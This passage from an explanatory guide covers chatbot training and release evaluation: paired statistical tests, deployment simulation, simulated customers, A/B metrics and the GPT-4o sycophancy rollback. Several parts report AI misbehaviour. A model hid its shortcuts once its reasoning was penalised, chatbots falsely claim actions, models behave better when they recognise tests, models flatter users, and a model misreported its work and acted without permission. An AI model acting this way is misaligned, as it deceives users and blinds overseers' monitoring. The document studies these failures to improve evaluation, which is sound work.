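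But if every reply about satay includes peanuts, RL has no better reply to reinforce, so the team has to add SFT examples first. Nie and colleagues also describe selecting prompts with low scores instead of varied scores. A mixture may be reasonable if the team uses the low-scoring prompts to find where examples are missing.

The age of the prompts matters too. The conversations used as RL prompts contain replies from whichever model version was live at the time. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much people used the characters, if they used them at all) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly people used them). Switching from an online form of DPO to GRPO had raised breadth by a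 similar 1.52%, so the choice of prompts can matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

Recent conversations also contain the latest version's bad habits, so Meta cleans the prompts first. Because training scores only the next reply, it can't directly reward a clarifying question for leading to a better answer two turns later. Simulating the rest of the conversation would address this, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

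### A penalty that hid the failure

Adding a penalty to the reward may not stop a bad habit, because a model can avoid the penalty by making the habit harder to detect instead of dropping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this at Google. The company meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

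With the penalty, shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone looking for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would therefore have missed a larger share of them than before. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

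Penalizing a chatbot's visible replies carries a similar risk. Suppose the cooking team penalizes the sentence "Your timer is set" whenever there is no timer. The chatbot may learn to make the same false claim in other words, and a count of the original sentence would fall to zero even though the problem remained. The penalty should therefore cover any false claim to have done something, whatever the wording. An honest "I can't set timers" should also score higher than a false claim. If annotators mark down both because neither gives the user a timer, training will do little to encourage the honest reply.

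## Testing a fix before and after release

Once the cooking team has retrained its chatbot to respect allergies, it has to decide whether to release the new model. That depends on whether the failure has become rarer, whether anything else has broken, and whether users are better off. The team can learn a good deal about failures before release by testing the model on stored conversations. It needs real users to find out whether they are better off, and they may like a change that harms them.

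### Prompts the model hasn't trained on

A held-out test uses conversations that the team kept out of training. For the allergy fix, these would include some conversations where the old model failed, some near cases such as the almond cake, and a random sample of other traffic.

The team should split the data into training and test sets by user, because one person's messages often repeat the same details. A model trained on someone's request for nut-free satay has an unfair advantage when tested on the same person's request for nut-free curry. Nie and colleagues also refreshed their held-out prompts periodically.

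Logged failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the team has logged 100 replies that ignored a user's allergy, and the old model fails on each of those prompts half the time. The log contains only the attempts that failed, so even an identical model would seem to fix about 50 of them. To avoid this, the team has to generate new replies from both models on the same prompts.

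### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 prompts. The old model fails 120. The new one repairs 60 of those failures but breaks 20 prompts that the old one handled well, so it fails 80:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 860 | 20 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 60 |

The failure rate has fallen from 12% to 8%. To check that this isn't luck, the team can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. McNemar's test ignores the 920 prompts on which both models got the same result, since those don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the other 80 prompts would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

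z = (repaired − broken) / √(repaired + broken) = (60 − 20) / √80 ≈ 4.5

A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

If the team treated 12% and 8% as results from two unrelated sets of prompts, z would be only about 3.0. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of this mistake for a typical case at Amazon, in which a model gets about half the questions right and two versions differ on about 10% of them. Ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is, so a team may dismiss a real decline as noise. With a paired test, the researchers detected a drop of only 0.79% in the accuracy of a small Llama model after storing some of its intermediate results less precisely.

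The test assumes that the prompts are independent. If 30 of the 60 repairs are variants of one request, those 30 provide little more evidence than a single repair.

A fix can make a model worse without the test showing a significant decline. Suppose the team tries 200 general cooking questions, and the new model repairs five answers and breaks six. That is no evidence of a decline, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 2.7 percentage points to a loss of 3.7. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then use enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

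Some qualities, such as being good company, can't be graded pass or fail. Before public launch, Meta had annotators chat with two versions at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The software continued the conversation with one of the two replies, picked at random so that the history wouldn't favour either model. From version 2 to version 7, each new version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons with its predecessor. Detecting differences this small takes a lot of data, since a 52% win rate in 1,000 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%.

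### Reading what broke

McNemar's test gives every prompt the same weight. If the 60 repairs fixed repeated recipes and one of the 20 breaks suggests a peanut sauce to someone with a nut allergy, the failure rate has improved but the chatbot has become more dangerous. Someone therefore has to read the 20 breaks, which may also have a common cause. If 15 of them are needless refusals to suggest nuts, the training data needs more examples of similar requests where suggesting nuts is safe.

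Other breaks will be noise. Kübler and colleagues explain that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the chip is processing. They cite research in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% after changes that should have had no effect. The team can measure this noise by running the old model twice. If 15 prompts go from pass to fail between those two runs, most of the 20 breaks are probably noise too. Running both models ten times on each of the 20 prompts would help separate real regressions from noise, and a person can discard any breaks that the judge graded wrongly.

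Knowing in advance which prompts an update will break would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these failures in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor answered the howler monkey. On one programming test, the old models had each solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. Sheng and Lu tested measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best measure depended on the task and the update, and the broken prompts weren't simply the ones that the old model had answered with the least confidence.

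These results suggest that a team that has retrained its model should keep its full set of test prompts, because retraining may change answers unexpectedly. To save money, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts whose answers are unlikely to change, and they cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the prompts whose answers did change. But they studied models that engineers had made cheaper to run, which should behave almost exactly as before.

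### Replaying past conversations

A test set covers only the situations somebody thought to include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which covers more by using ordinary traffic. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An LLM judge labels the replies, and the share with a given failure is the forecast rate for live use. After release, the same judge measures the real rate. Another automated check searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.

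The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three updates, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts seven (54%). For the update to GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right about all four changes and the hard prompts about two.

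The size of the advantage is uncertain because there are so few cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses also concerned extremism. The unsafe rate for extremism was 0.0% in every version tested, so that test could not have predicted a change in either direction.

Forecasting the exact rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was a good guess. The simulation did better than the assumption for the rates that did change, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

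The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rate with its live rate. The two should have matched but didn't, so the error came mainly from the simulation not reproducing the live system closely enough. Any team can run this check first, by replaying traffic with the model already in service and comparing the resulting failure rates with the known ones.

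Models often recognize written tests and may behave better in them, which is another reason to use replayed conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The main limit is that the candidate model writes only one reply in each conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, and no user responds to the candidate's reply. The method therefore can't show whether a slightly flattering model would draw someone further into a delusion over 50 messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but the judges in the main study labelled only the final reply, so they were not looking for failures that build up over a conversation. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs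 in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Using public conversations instead

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that estimates for the three newest models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could help an outside auditor find large differences between models, but it is not accurate enough to decide a release when two models are close.

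The errors were much larger for six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, such as misrepresenting how much work it has done. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios. The researchers suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults such as false statements. They also warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's other models.

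### Simulated customers

A simulated user can continue the conversation after the new model's reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, tests its customer-service chatbots this way. A language model plays a customer with a goal and a manner of speaking. When the chatbot calls a tool, such as one that looks up a card delivery, the simulator returns an invented result, so the test doesn't affect real accounts.

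To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four past versions of a chatbot. The same version ranked best in both sets, and the same version ranked worst, but the middle two were in opposite orders. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With a simpler simulator, which asked a language model to play the customer without detailed planning, the best version ranked last.

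The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. A chatbot that does well with talkative customers may still struggle with someone who types only "card?".

Nubank uses the simulator only to choose which versions to test live. For a new chatbot that managed bank cards, the selected version needlessly transferred 16.0% of simulated customers to a human, down from 22.4% for the first draft. In a later A/B test against the chatbot it replaced, it raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised the satisfaction survey score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) by 36.69 points. The new chatbot could also handle more kinds of request than the old one, so it's unclear how much the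 simulation contributed to these gains.

The researchers then tried 29 configurations of the new chatbot in over 16,000 simulated conversations. Testing them all on real customers would have been slow and exposed many people to bad ones. The model they chose failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the model in service, so they improved its prompt before any customer used it. In a live test, the revised chatbot raised the share of customers who finished without a human by a further 8.82 percentage points and left satisfaction about the same. The simulation can't replace the live test, partly because it uses invented tool results, which can't reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

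### What an A/B test measures

Meta compares the two groups in its A/B tests on two measures of engagement:

- breadth = the average, over all users, of the share of days on which each was active
- depth = total engagement divided by the number of users who were active at all

The lift is the percentage difference between the new model's figure and the old one's. Nie and colleagues don't say what they add up to get total engagement, but messages would be one possibility. Suppose each group has three users and the test lasts a week:

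| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 7 days, 140 messages | 7 days, 140 messages |
| Occasional user | 2 days, 10 messages | 2 days, 10 messages |
| Reluctant user | Never active | 1 day, 3 messages |
| Breadth | 43% | 48% |
| Depth | 75 messages | 51 messages |

The new model raises breadth by 11% and lowers depth by 32%, although nobody used it less. Depth fell because the new model attracted a light user, who lowered the average. Conversely, a model that drives light users away can raise depth. A team should read the two measures together, or calculate total engagement over everyone in the group.

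Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch had a positive lift in both breadth and depth. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, at 8.8%, and gained 11.2% in depth.

An A/B test can also show whether a fix works in live use, if the team runs the same judge on both groups' conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the team would need about 2,300 conversations in each group, and for a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, about 23,500. These numbers assume the judge makes no mistakes and each conversation comes from a different user, so a real test would need more. The team should keep running the judge after the full release, because new faults can enter through the surrounding software, as they did at Anthropic.

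### The failure of version 12

Meta's one clear setback came from over-optimizing for its own measure of quality. Before each release, the team calculates a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic, which looked like the largest improvement so far, but only 43.7% on traffic from Meta's internal tool. In the A/B test, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

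Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies, and its scores are reliable only for similar replies. RL keeps moving the chatbot towards whatever scores well, so with enough training it can start producing unfamiliar kinds of reply that the reward model overrates. The win rate then keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

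The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. It also looks for large gaps between the two kinds of traffic. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and raised engagement again.

The 65% ceiling is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases, only one of which failed, and another product would need its own ceiling. The gap between the two win rates is probably a more useful warning. A large improvement could push a win rate above 65%, but it should not make the model lose to its predecessor on other traffic. Both win rates come from offline tests, so a team can act on them before any user receives the model.

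### Whether engagement shows benefit

For an entertainment product, engagement is reasonable evidence that people like it, because they use it by choice, but weaker evidence that it does them good. Nie and colleagues say the characters are meant to support social connection and well-being as well as entertainment, but they report no measure of either. A lonely person who talks to a character every night instead of calling a friend raises both breadth and depth. Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours with ChatGPT while it encouraged a delusion, would also raise both.

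Engagement can also fall when a chatbot improves, since users who get the right answer the first time send fewer messages.

The alternatives to engagement are flawed too. Surveys cover only the people who answer them, and thumbs-up ratings have the biases that Meta found. A practical compromise is to keep engagement as one measure and add others whose bad results can't be offset by higher engagement. For a product with a clear task, the team can count how often users complete it, as Nubank does. For companionship, it could ask a random sample of users some weeks later whether the conversations had helped, and count signs of emotional reliance in both groups. If reliance rises, the team holds back the release even if engagement also rises.

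### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested this explanation.

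The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers were vaguely uneasy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a less favorable account of the decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the investigation, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Earlier warnings had come in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling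 emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have made the service unstable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

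A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, so it would not have prevented this. A small paired test comparing sycophancy in the old and new models might have caught the problem, but only if it used the new model with all its changes combined, because each change had looked harmless separately.

### Promises and later evidence

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not reveal dependence, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied for months.

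In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It might also let volunteers try some models early. Most importantly, it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

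The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches came in September 2026. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled a model due in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it carried out tasks without asking permission. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, so cancelling a release over deception is a change. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that users love and only the testers dislike.

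OpenAI has also published some unflattering results, such as the lower self-harm score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits its promise to explain known limitations.

The commercial pressure that favoured the update remains. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. It also reports that GPT-5 was not connecting emotionally enough with users and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That target gives staff a reason to prefer a warmer model, whatever the release rules are.

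It is harder to tell how much sycophancy remains. Soon after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes might help but that a full solution would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models. Sheahan and Carroll's 2026 study lists 19 kinds of misbehaviour, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure sycophancy in other tests. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle this, since a model that fails 45% of the time could still pass all five. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, almost a year and a half after the rollback, OpenAI was putting growing emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong, so it evidently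 did not consider the problem solved.
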